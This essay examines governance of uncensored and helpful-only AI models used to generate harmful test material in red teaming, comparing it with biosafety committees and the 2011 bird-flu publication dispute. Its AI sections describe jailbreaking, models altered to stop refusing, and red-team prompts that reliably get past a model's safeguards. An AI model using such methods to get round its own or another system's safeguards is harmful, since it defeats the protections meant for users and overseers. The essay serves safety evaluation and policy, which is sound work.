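# Governing the use of uncensored AI models in red teaming

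## What it means to test AI safety with a model that does not refuse

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by trying, with permission, to make it fail or cause harm. The US military used the term by the 1960s, when it modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and computer security later adopted it (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). AI developers now red-team large language models, which write text on request, and the European Union's AI Act requires some developers to do so. To test whether a chatbot turns away a would-be fraudster, or whether a filter catches a threat, testers need examples of fraudulent requests or threats, often thousands of them. A language model could write these in an afternoon, but developers train most language models to refuse.

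*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes how a Polish software firm built a filter that flags Polish text in five categories, including hate, crime and self-harm. Most of the training data consisted of statements, such as abusive posts, but a chatbot's filter mostly receives instructions, so the team asked a commercial OpenAI model to write short harmful instructions in Polish. They got 340 on crime and, after discarding 12 refusals, 272 on sexual content. For self-harm, the provider's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. The team chose not to trick the model and instead wrote a small program that combined verbs, targets, actions and contexts into grammatical sentences.

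Templates like these take little effort and carry little risk, but they can only rearrange the words they are given, and synthetic text made up about four in ten of the self-harm examples in the training set. Collecting real material has a drawback too, because real abuse involves both an abuser and a victim. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of the field, lists reducing reliance on such sensitive data as one reason researchers generate harmful text. Some researchers have gone further than the Polish team and used a model that does not refuse.

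### Models with and without refusals

Models learn to refuse in a late round of training, in which people or automated graders score their answers and the training rewards them for turning down harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. This training changes which requests a model will answer but has little effect on what it knows. A provider can also place a separate filter in front of the model, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Such a filter hindered Górski and colleagues more than the model's own training did.

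An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. An *uncensored model* (some writers prefer "unaligned") is a publicly available open-weight model that somebody has trained or altered so that it seldom refuses. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports that altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average in its tests, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Jailbreaking, by contrast, means wording a prompt so that an ordinary model produces what it would normally withhold. A provider can patch its model against a jailbreak, but nobody can patch an uncensored model on someone else's computer, because the alteration is in the weights and every copy includes it.

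Developers also have versions of their own models without refusal training, called *helpful-only models*, which they normally keep in-house for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several such versions, taken at different points in training. Development does not always produce a helpful-only model as a by-product. If a company trains a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, it has to build the helpful-only version on purpose, as Bowen and colleagues note. *Unsafeguarded model* is the umbrella term for uncensored and helpful-only models.

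Companies have used these words loosely. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of earlier models without stating how low the refusal rate was, and that Meta described tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused requests. Some models fall between the two definitions. In 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant blocks lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer risky security requests and offers it only through a vetted programme, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* (2026). In both cases the company decided who could use the less guarded model, whereas anyone can download an uncensored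 one.

### The evaluation pipeline

An *evaluation pipeline* is the full sequence of work, from choosing a generating model, through producing, sorting and storing material, to testing and publication. Most accounts of red teaming skip the early steps. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reduces the usual exercise to four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, have them draw out bad behaviour, and analyse what they found. Making test material is not listed separately and is treated as part of the third step. Official guidance is also limited. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes both red teaming and test construction from its best-practice document on evaluations, and these are the two areas where an unsafeguarded model would be used. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*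 (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluations in general as "only beginning to emerge".

In *X-Guard*, a university project, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) set out to build a filter that would recognise harmful text in 132 languages.

The researchers began by choosing an uncensored model to do the writing. A downloaded model can run on their own machines, where no provider can see or block the requests. This is convenient, but it removes the only outside check that the Polish team encountered.

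The two researchers then took questions from existing public collections of test prompts and had the uncensored model answer them. Other teams also write new prompts, or mix sources. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 makers and users of such datasets for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. One interviewee used a language model for breadth and people for the subtler cases.

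The next step was to sort and label the texts, and the right label was not always clear. Upadhayay and Behzadan had a panel of automated judges, mostly other language models, label each text, and counted it as unsafe if at least two judges labelled it so. They had noticed that different judges gave different labels to the same answer. People also find labelling hard. One of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed did not know how to label prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Another asked how to label fictional bomb-making instructions, where the model has engaged with a terrible request but produced nothing that anyone could use. Automated judges are still attractive because there can be so much text to label. One interviewee helped to run a competition that produced more than two million chats.

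Next the researchers tested the target, their own filter. They took 500 of the uncensored model's answers, translated them, and ran more than 65,000 samples through the filter. It labelled 97.2% of the English texts correctly and 70.4% across all the languages. A label counted as correct if it matched the jury's. The researchers had also trained the filter on the jury's labels, so the English figure partly measures how well the filter reproduces the jury's labelling.

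The last step is to store or publish the material. Upadhayay and Behzadan publicly released their models and dataset, including some 39,000 answers translated into 132 languages, about five million items. Before the release, parts of the material had passed through outside companies' services, one for moderation and one for translation. Górski and colleagues instead kept their synthetic Polish text in access-controlled storage and flagged it as "sensitive labelled data rather than as redistributable text". The contrast is odd because the restricted text consisted of short requests with no instructions in them, while the public text consisted of answers.

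### What the unsafeguarded model is for

That difference between requests and answers matters a good deal for how much caution a project needs, so it helps to separate the jobs an unsafeguarded model can do.

A model that does not refuse can write test prompts. For example, a games company might have it write five thousand abusive messages to check whether a chat filter catches insults. *SSP-Bench* (2026) automates a more general version of this: a language model reads older red-team collections and reports of real AI incidents, then writes new requests that a safe model should refuse. A leaked file of such prompts would usually do little damage, because asking for something dangerous does not supply it. Prompts that reliably get past a particular model's safeguards are an exception, because anyone who obtained them could use them against that model. Writing test prompts is also the task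 that least requires an unsafeguarded model. The Polish team's commercial model wrote hundreds of prompts about crime with its safeguards on.

A model that does not refuse can write harmful reference answers, which are examples of the bad output that a filter or grader must learn to recognise. In a mild case, a shop could have the model write sneering replies to customers who ask for a refund, then check that its chatbot's filter blocks them. Refusals are a much bigger obstacle here, because these answers are exactly what a safeguarded model withholds. The answers also carry most of the danger, since a good one may work if someone uses it.

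*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used one uncensored model both to write a hundred questions in each of ten harmful categories and to produce five different responses to each question. The study also checked whether machine-written harmful text is a fair substitute for real examples. Uncensored models rewrote 200 harmful posts from the web forum 4chan. A moderation tool still classified 184 of them as harmful, and the tests showed no significant difference between those and the originals. This is some reassurance, but rewriting keeps a post close to its original, so the result is weaker evidence about text that a model writes from scratch.

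The remaining use of a model that does not refuse is to show what it can do. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could flood a website with convincing fake restaurant reviews. If the model refuses, the tester still doesn't know whether it could. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards, because the two results together support decisions that neither supports alone. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may be acceptable behind a provider's controls but clearly unsafe to release as open weights. A model that complies with everything but has no dangerous abilities may be safe to deploy, though its compliance is a warning that a more capable successor will need better safeguards. Anthropic still used a helpful-only version for this purpose when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns.

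An unrelated uncensored model from the internet won't work for this last job, because the result has to be about the model under test. Outsiders can test an altered copy of an open-weight model, but for a closed model they depend on the developer. Bowen and colleagues found that government and independent evaluators mostly saw only the safeguarded version.

### The model, its outputs and the findings

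Rules can apply to the model, its outputs or the findings of the test, and these three differ considerably. The games company, for example, has a model that writes abuse on request and a file of five thousand abusive messages that the model wrote. After the test it also has a finding, perhaps that its filter misses insults in one regional dialect.

A company can restrict access to a helpful-only model, though it then has to protect the weights from theft. It is mostly too late to control access to an uncensored model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that releasing open weights is irreversible, because a hosting site can take down its own copy, which does deter casual users, but not the copies that people have already saved. Forbidding one laboratory to hold such a model therefore does little to limit who has it. Outputs are easier to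 control, at least until publication, because the people who made them can restrict access to the file or delete it. Findings are harder to control, because a finding may be a single sentence and everyone else needs it. If other companies knew about the dialect problem, the game's players would benefit, but so would anyone looking for a way to insult them.

Research or technology is called *dual use* when it can serve both good and harmful purposes. The file of abusive messages that trains a filter could also train a machine to abuse people. *Information hazard* is a narrower term for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause or enable harm. Because the information must be true, an accurate bomb recipe is an information hazard but the fictional one is not, however alarming it looks in a dataset.

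*Marginal risk* is the harm that a release adds beyond the harm people could already do without it. Low marginal risk is the strongest argument for relaxed rules. If anyone can download an uncensored model and generate the same five thousand insults, publishing them adds almost no harm. I would not extend this argument much beyond insults.

Sorting, labelling and checking a dataset for accuracy saves its next user real work, and a finding about which attacks succeed against which product may be new to everyone. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can accumulate into a large one over many releases.

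Red teams differ in how much they disclose. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-team exercises. The organisers of three published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those three released the full set of 38,961 attacks. The organisers had no common standard for what to share. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for future exercises, including which AI tools assist the testers and why, who will see the reports, and what justifies withholding any details.

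Testers may be poorly placed to answer such questions alone. All 22 practitioners in the interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from outside the field on red teaming, although one said that only professionals could judge whether an answer about poison gas was accurate. Other material, such as a list of insults, does not need a chemist's review. The governance problem is to decide which stages of the pipeline need review, who should do it, and what the testers may disclose afterwards. Biologists have been debating the same decisions for risky experiments since 1974.

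## From 1974: committees that review risky biology before it starts

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from two different organisms, making *recombinant DNA*, and to copy the result by putting it into bacteria. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Nobody knew what would happen if bacteria carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus got out of the laboratory and into people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to voluntarily put off some of these experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. These were experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.

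The assessment took place in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, in California. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the participants concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had formed an advisory committee in 1974. In 1976 this committee published guidelines that required funded institutions to set up *institutional biosafety committees* (IBCs) to oversee recombinant-DNA experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

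Members of Congress later introduced several bills to regulate the field. None passed, and *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, an article about institutions that share their biosafety reviews, attributes this partly to the success of the guidelines. Some cities made their own rules. Review by an IBC has remained a condition of federal funding.

### How a committee reviews an experiment

In its current guidelines, NIH (2024) requires each committee to have at least five members who together can judge the safety of recombinant-DNA work. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no tie to the institution apart from the committee. NIH suggests, for example, local health officials or people active in environmental concerns. An institution that works with the more dangerous microbes, or grows more than ten litres of culture, must also appoint a biological safety officer, who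 inspects laboratories and sits on the committee. NIH recommends but does not require a member from the laboratory technical staff.

Suppose a microbiologist wants to see how *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, gets inside human cells. She plans to give the bacterium a jellyfish gene that makes it glow green, then film it in a dish of cells. The gene will sit on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide.

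She has to make the first risk assessment herself. She starts from NIH's four *risk groups*, which rank microbes by the harm they do to healthy adults. She then chooses one of four *biosafety levels*, which are sets of laboratory precautions. The table shows the risk groups beside the biosafety levels, whose descriptions come from the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

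| Number | Microbes in this risk group | Laboratory at this biosafety level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not associated with disease in healthy adults | Open benches and standard good practice |
| 2 | Disease is rarely serious; treatment or prevention is often available | Restricted access during work; steps that could splash or make a mist take place in safety cabinets |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease; treatment or prevention may be available | Special engineering and design; staff train to handle potentially lethal microbes |
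| 4 | Serious or lethal disease; usually no treatment or prevention | The strictest containment, with a supervisor controlling who enters |

The two numbers often match, but they don't have to. Dengue virus belongs to risk group 2, and researchers may grow it at level 2, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with it. *Salmonella* is also in group 2, and making it glow does not make it more dangerous, so level 2 is the obvious choice. Other cases are less obvious, and NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process".

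Next she works out who has to approve the plan. Some experiments are exempt. For example, she would normally not have to register the work if she put the jellyfish gene into the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For certain other low-risk experiments, she would only have to notify the committee when the work begins. She would need the committee's approval in advance to alter a microbe from risk group 2 or above, or to transfer recombinant genes into people. A few experiments need more than the committee's approval. Cloning the genes for the most lethal toxins, such as botulinum, also requires clearance from NIH's policy office. Giving a microbe resistance to a drug may require approval from the NIH director, after at least 15 days of public comment.

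This last rule could affect even the glowing *Salmonella*. Biologists often add an antibiotic-resistance gene to the plasmid so that the antibiotic will kill every bacterium that did not take up the plasmid. If *Salmonella* already acquires that resistance in nature, the local committee can decide. If it does not, and the resistance could make disease harder to control, the director decides. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure of the category to register the experiment anyway.

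Her registration document must state the source of the DNA, the kind of sequence she is inserting, the bacterium and plasmid she will use, the foreign protein the bacterium will make and the containment she proposes. The committee then makes its own assessment of the containment and examines the laboratory, the procedures and the training of the staff. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI*, an article on how such committees handle applications, adds protective equipment and plans for spills to the list. A member who works on her project, or has a direct financial interest in it, may supply information but may not otherwise take part. She can start once the committee approves the plan.

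She must return to the committee if she changes the protocol, and she must report accidents. If a student in a level 2 lab jabs a finger with a contaminated needle, the institution must notify NIH immediately, because this is an overt exposure. At levels 3 and 4, even a potential exposure requires immediate notice, according to a comparison of current and proposed rules from NIH (2026). The institution has thirty days to report other significant accidents, illnesses and violations.

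If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for recombinant-DNA research, or require it to get NIH's approval in advance for any or all of its recombinant-DNA projects. The rules cover all such work at a funded institution, including projects that NIH does not pay for. One careless laboratory can therefore put the grants of other laboratories at the institution at risk, which gives them a reason to care what it does.

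### Experiments that are safe to do but risky to publish

All of these checks concern people the bacteria might physically reach. The guidelines' stated purpose is to specify "biosafety practices and containment principles", and in 2018 NIH proposed rewording it to make clear that the focus was biosafety. The registration document does not cover what a stranger could do with the published paper.

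This hardly matters for the glowing *Salmonella*. In 2001, however, Australian researchers looking for a way to make mice infertile reported that they had altered the mousepox virus, and that the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, so a biosafety committee could reasonably have approved the work. The worry was that somebody might apply the method to smallpox, a related virus. Later that year, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died.

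The US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider how biology might guard against misuse. Its *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report, named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that deserved review before they began. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
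- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species that a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Unlike the risk groups, which classify microbes by the disease they cause, this list classifies experiments by what they would make possible. Under the NIH guidelines, some experiments on drug resistance already went to the director, but most of the list was new to the committees.

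Fink's committee wanted to build on the existing system. IBCs would screen for the seven kinds of experiment, NIH's recombinant-DNA advisory committee would take the hard cases, and scientists and journals would govern publication themselves. A new national board would advise on the whole system. The government created this board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in 2004, but gave it no power to stop an experiment or a paper. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) note in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* that the board helped establish the term *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), on which the government based binding policies after a dispute over bird-flu research in 2011.

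Expanding an IBC's duties to cover misuse is harder than expanding them to cover another microbe. A member who can tell whether a safety cabinet is adequate may not know what a terrorist would find useful. The community representatives speak for people who live near the laboratory, but a published method can reach readers anywhere. A file of harmful answers from a language model is an extreme case of the same problem, because it cannot infect anyone and the danger depends entirely on who reads it and what they do next.

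### How well the committees work

Outsiders have seen little of the work IBCs do, so it is hard to tell how well IBCs do even the job they were designed for. For most of the IBCs' history, institutions had to provide minutes only on request, and NIH encouraged open meetings but did not require them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the people who run the system.

Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, committee chairs, compliance staff and researchers in Reno, Nevada, for two days in October 2024 to discuss a new federal policy on dual-use research, which many IBC staff expected to have to apply. The research team transcribed 16 small-group discussions and two large ones and coded them by theme. Participants found the policy's key terms so unclear that two institutions could interpret the same rules differently. One said that the people responsible "literally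 don't know how to apply this".

The organisers had invited people through professional networks and asked about a policy that had not yet taken effect. The workshop is good evidence that experienced staff struggle with vague rules, but not of how often IBCs make mistakes on ordinary experiments like the glowing *Salmonella*. Gillum and colleagues also draw on earlier studies of laboratories. In one, Basbug and co-workers found that lead researchers with high status in their institutions often resisted safety requirements. In another, Evans and Silbey found that researchers may disregard rules they consider badly designed or poorly suited to laboratory work. Both findings matter because an IBC has to rely on the lead researcher for the first risk assessment and for most of what it learns after approval.

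Surveys of practitioners have mostly not asked how many hazards the committees miss. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed people in the field in 2025 and 2026 about what a new NIH policy should cover and how to streamline review. Their answers can show where the rules waste time, but a committee's own staff are poorly placed to count the hazards it has missed. *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), from the think tank Institute for Progress, suggested that NIH check more directly by reviewing IBCs on a regular schedule, carrying out spot audits and publishing the findings without naming institutions.

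NIH has since made the committees easier to study. A March 2025 notice requires institutions to post the approved minutes of every IBC meeting held on or after 1 June 2025, with permitted redactions (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). NIH also began publishing the names of all members. Researchers can now compare how committees treat similar experiments, but the minutes still do not show whether a laboratory followed the conditions it agreed to.

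### The proposed rules of 2026

In September 2025 NIH announced a wider reform, arguing that some common recombinant techniques no longer needed so much oversight and that other hazards needed more. It held six regional listening sessions, and in August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October, and NIH (2026) scheduled the final version for autumn 2026.

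The current guidelines apply to recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA. A laboratory that grows an unmodified but deadly bacterium can fall outside them, although most IBCs choose to review such work anyway. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions as well as genetically modified cells and organisms, but not plants. An institution would have to assure NIH in writing that it complied, and NIH would have to approve that assurance at least every four years. Approval of each project would last no more than three years.

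The draft would make low-risk work easier to approve. The whole committee must now review every experiment that needs approval, but under the draft one member or a small group could approve some of them. The glowing *Salmonella* shows how hard it is to define which experiments qualify. It is a modified microbe from risk group 2, which suggests full review, but the modification is a plasmid with a harmless marker gene, a change on the list for quicker approval.

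The draft would also change how the institution reports the student's accident with the needle. The current rules require it to notify NIH immediately, whatever treatment the student needs. Under the draft, if the student needed treatment aimed specifically at *Salmonella*, the institution would have to notify NIH within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. If first aid was enough, it would handle the accident itself and would not have to notify NIH. In both cases, it would have to post the incident report on a public website and keep it there for at least five years.

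Public reporting helps other laboratories learn from accidents, but it may discourage people from admitting mistakes that nobody else noticed. To address this, the draft proposes a national data centre to which institutions could confidentially report near misses. NIH promises not to use these reports to enforce rules or cut funding, unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. The exception is understandable, but it means a laboratory cannot be sure of protection until it knows how the incident turned out.

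### Criticisms of the system and replies to them

Critics say the quality of review depends too much on the institution. The Institute for Progress complained of a "patchwork" of policies that left biosafety and biosecurity to universities' discretion. Money is part of the problem. NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) records a meeting with a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of pathogen research, including a request that IBCs receive resources similar to those of other institutional committees.

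Defenders of local review reply that institutions differ. Training slides in Nova Southeastern University's *NIH Guidelines Overview* call flexibility "a two-sided coin", because it accommodates this variety but can leave people unsure what NIH expects. According to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), participants at a meeting with the American Society for Microbiology suggested giving biosafety officers more autonomy in place of NIH approval for certain experiments. Local staff know which freezer is unreliable and which laboratory is short of trained people, so it makes sense to let them set conditions for a particular room. But that knowledge is a weak reason for two universities to put the same experiment in different categories.

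Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. An IBC may consist mostly of the institution's employees, who review their colleagues' work and whose employer benefits when research goes ahead. The current rule excludes members who work on a project or have a direct financial interest in it, and NIH proposes to also exclude those with "any other conflict of interest". Friendship and deference to a famous colleague would be hard to police under either rule. The two outside members are the main structural safeguard. They can ask awkward questions without worrying about promotion, but on a five-person committee the insiders can outvote them.

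The largest gap is privately funded research. Federal biosafety policies generally do not cover it, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIH invites companies to follow its guidelines voluntarily and relaxes the conflict-of-interest rule for those that do. An employee on such a company's committee may help approve a project in which they have a direct financial interest, as long as they do not work on it.

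Private laboratories face some regulation. A 2002 law requires anyone who holds certain dangerous agents and toxins (68 as of August 2024) to register with the government, whoever pays for the research. In 2022 the register included 234 organisations and 8,516 people, and violations can bring fines. But registration depends on the list, so a company with no federal funding that works on an unlisted microbe may face no federal requirement to consult a committee.

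Biosafety Now wants universal rules written into law. The case for keeping the rules as funding conditions is that NIH can revise them without waiting for Congress, which is valuable in a field that changes quickly. NIH amended the guidelines 28 times between July 1994 and September 2024. However, funding conditions do not apply to laboratories that do not take the funding. Gillum and colleagues report a related fear that stricter rules for federally funded science could push risky work into places with less oversight.

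## 2011 to 2024: the dispute over publishing bird-flu experiments and the rules it produced

The NSABB, the advisory board that grew out of the Fink report, worked "in relative obscurity" until 2011, according to founding members Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. In 2005 it reviewed two manuscripts on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed at least 50 million people, and advised open publication. In autumn 2011 the government asked the board about two papers on bird flu.

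### Two papers and two votes

H5N1 is a bird-flu virus that occasionally infects people. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because confirmed cases leave out mild infections that nobody tested, but the 1918 flu virus killed about 2.5% of the people it infected. H5N1 did not spread reliably from one person to another.

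Some respected virologists thought that the H5N1 bird-flu virus would never spread easily among people. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, was not convinced and decided to find out, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, pursued the same question by a different method. NIH helped to fund both teams, and each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how influenza would spread among people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

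*Gain-of-function research* is biologists' term for any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. The dispute that began in 2011 was about the small part that makes pathogens more dangerous.

The board thought the main finding was worth knowing, because it meant that H5N1 had the potential to cause a pandemic. But it worried that the papers contained enough detail for somebody else to make the virus. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the members voted unanimously in December 2011 that the journals should not print either paper in full. The journals could print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had never made such a recommendation before.

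In January 2012, 36 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments on how H5N1 spreads, which they later extended to a year. In February, the WHO brought experts together to discuss the two studies. Both research teams presented unpublished data there, answered questions about what their viruses could do, and then revised their papers.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper, once he had made some scientific clarifications.

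The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the two sides read Fouchier's paper differently. The majority thought the altered virus was not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not soon help anyone do harm. One of the paper's authors had explained that ferrets died only if researchers put the virus directly into their airways, not if they caught it from each other. The minority thought the altered virus looked as dangerous as the original and that the paper would immediately help a malicious reader. The members had also seen unpublished data on H5N1 in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. Outsiders can see neither, so they cannot tell how much this evidence contributed to the reversal.

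### Why nobody could share the missing details

No system existed for sharing the papers' full details securely, though the December recommendation depended on one. The journals' editors said they would consider printing shortened papers only if influenza researchers and health officials could still get the full details. The US government began designing a system to give secure access to people with suitable credentials.

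Such a system might have to serve a laboratory in Indonesia that tests poultry from local markets and wants to know which mutations to look for. Whoever ran the system would have to decide whether the laboratory qualified, deliver the information safely, and prevent the staff from passing it on, and would need the authority to do this in another country. Governments had reasons to be suspicious of the idea. The WHO warned in December 2011 that the new research could undermine an international agreement on pandemic influenza reached earlier that year, according to a statement that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy reprinted in *h5n1 transmissable research key documents at 1 jan 2012* (2012). Several board members feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding information that could protect them.

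By March officials had still not found a workable system. In November the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) described a "binary" choice between publishing openly and severely restricting distribution, for example by classifying the research.

Imperiale and Casadevall trace this to a 1985 Reagan administration directive that allowed scientists to publish fundamental research freely unless the government classified it. Classifying the bird-flu papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories and had already discussed it with colleagues. Redaction had no clear legal basis in the United States, except possibly under export controls.

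The March votes are harder to interpret because this system was missing. The option the members had preferred in December was unavailable, so they were comparing publication with no publication. All of them, including the six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, agreed that some form of controlled access was critically needed. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the National Academies' record of a later workshop, includes Imperiale's blunter view that the journals, the authors and NIH had not heeded the board's first recommendation.

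### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed a licence from the Dutch government, which decided that sending the paper to an American journal counted as an export. The American debate had surprised Dutch ministers, and the only legal instrument they could find that applied to a scientific paper was a 2009 European Union regulation on exporting goods and knowledge that could help someone make weapons, according to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*.

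Fouchier refused at first, saying, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest and received the licence at the end of April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the gap to the licence, although Fouchier also had to make clarifications for the board.

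Fouchier's employer, a medical centre, went to court to establish that researchers did not need export licences to publish. The regulation exempted basic research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified because he had wanted to understand how the virus spreads. In September 2013 the court rejected this argument. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court annulled the judgment on a technicality, because the medical centre had received its licence and so had no case to bring.

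The ruling left the main question unanswered. In a reply to parliament published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette, the Dutch government said the ruling left its system of export controls intact. That August, Van der Bruggen still found the legal basis unclear. The virologists' society pointed out that nobody knew whether Fouchier could have published in a European journal without a licence. Applying this check at a border is strange, since a reader in Rotterdam could misuse the paper as easily as a reader in Boston.

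### Who gains more from publication

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper on information hazards supplied the usual definition of the term and distinguished several types. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. An *attention hazard* arises when discussion draws people towards a danger, even if the facts are already public. Redacting the bird-flu papers could have reduced only the data hazard. Fouchier had already told an audience in Malta that the experiment had worked, and months of headlines then spread the news to the wider public.

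Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that when people try to impose secrecy late, the public quarrel over a paper shows malicious people which methods the experts fear. They cite a report that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

Supporters of publication argued mainly that it would improve surveillance. Fouchier said that if health officials knew which mutations helped H5N1 to spread, they could look for them in wild and farmed birds and stamp out dangerous outbreaks early. All the mutations in his virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain. The board's majority accepted that the data might help in choosing which vaccines to develop and stockpile.

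The minority doubted that defenders could use the information in time. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and a fixed list of mutations could distract inspectors from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The disagreement was as much about how well public health agencies worked as about the virus, because a list of mutations is more useful to a country that sequences samples from its poultry markets every week than to one that rarely tests them.

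Fouchier also argued that terrorists had much easier options than a difficult virology project. Whether that is reassuring depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues point out that if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, an easy discovery can be shared widely, because those states probably have it or soon will. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery may be dangerous, because it gets them past a step that would have stopped most of them. They add that information matters most when it supplies the hardest missing piece of a project or makes up for something else the attacker lacks, such as money or equipment.

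Secrecy also prevents other scientists from checking whether a danger is real. In 2013 a research team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery but, at the team's request, withheld the genetic sequence until an antidote existed. Without the sequence, few laboratories could work on an antidote or test the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that existing antitoxins did work. Imperiale and Casadevall still regard the decision to withhold the sequence as responsible, given what the editors knew. But it delayed the discovery that existing antitoxins worked, and the delay would have been much more serious if the toxin had been as dangerous as it first seemed.

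The Australian government reasoned that publishing the 2001 mousepox paper would warn other teams, who might otherwise make the same change to a more contagious virus without realising what it would do. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Others replied that it helped anyone who wanted to defeat the smallpox vaccine, and that the researchers could have predicted the result and avoided the experiment.

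The argument for waiting is strongest when the facts are uncertain, because a journal can publish a withheld method later but cannot recall a published one. A published method may also become more dangerous over time, since a genetic sequence that only a few specialists can use today may be usable by many more people once DNA is cheaper to make. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise caution when a hazard is uncertain, but warn that too much caution can keep people from finding out how large the hazard is. They suggest looking for the form of disclosure that most helps defenders relative to attackers, such as sharing a result first with the makers of an antidote. The board had asked for essentially this approach in December 2011.

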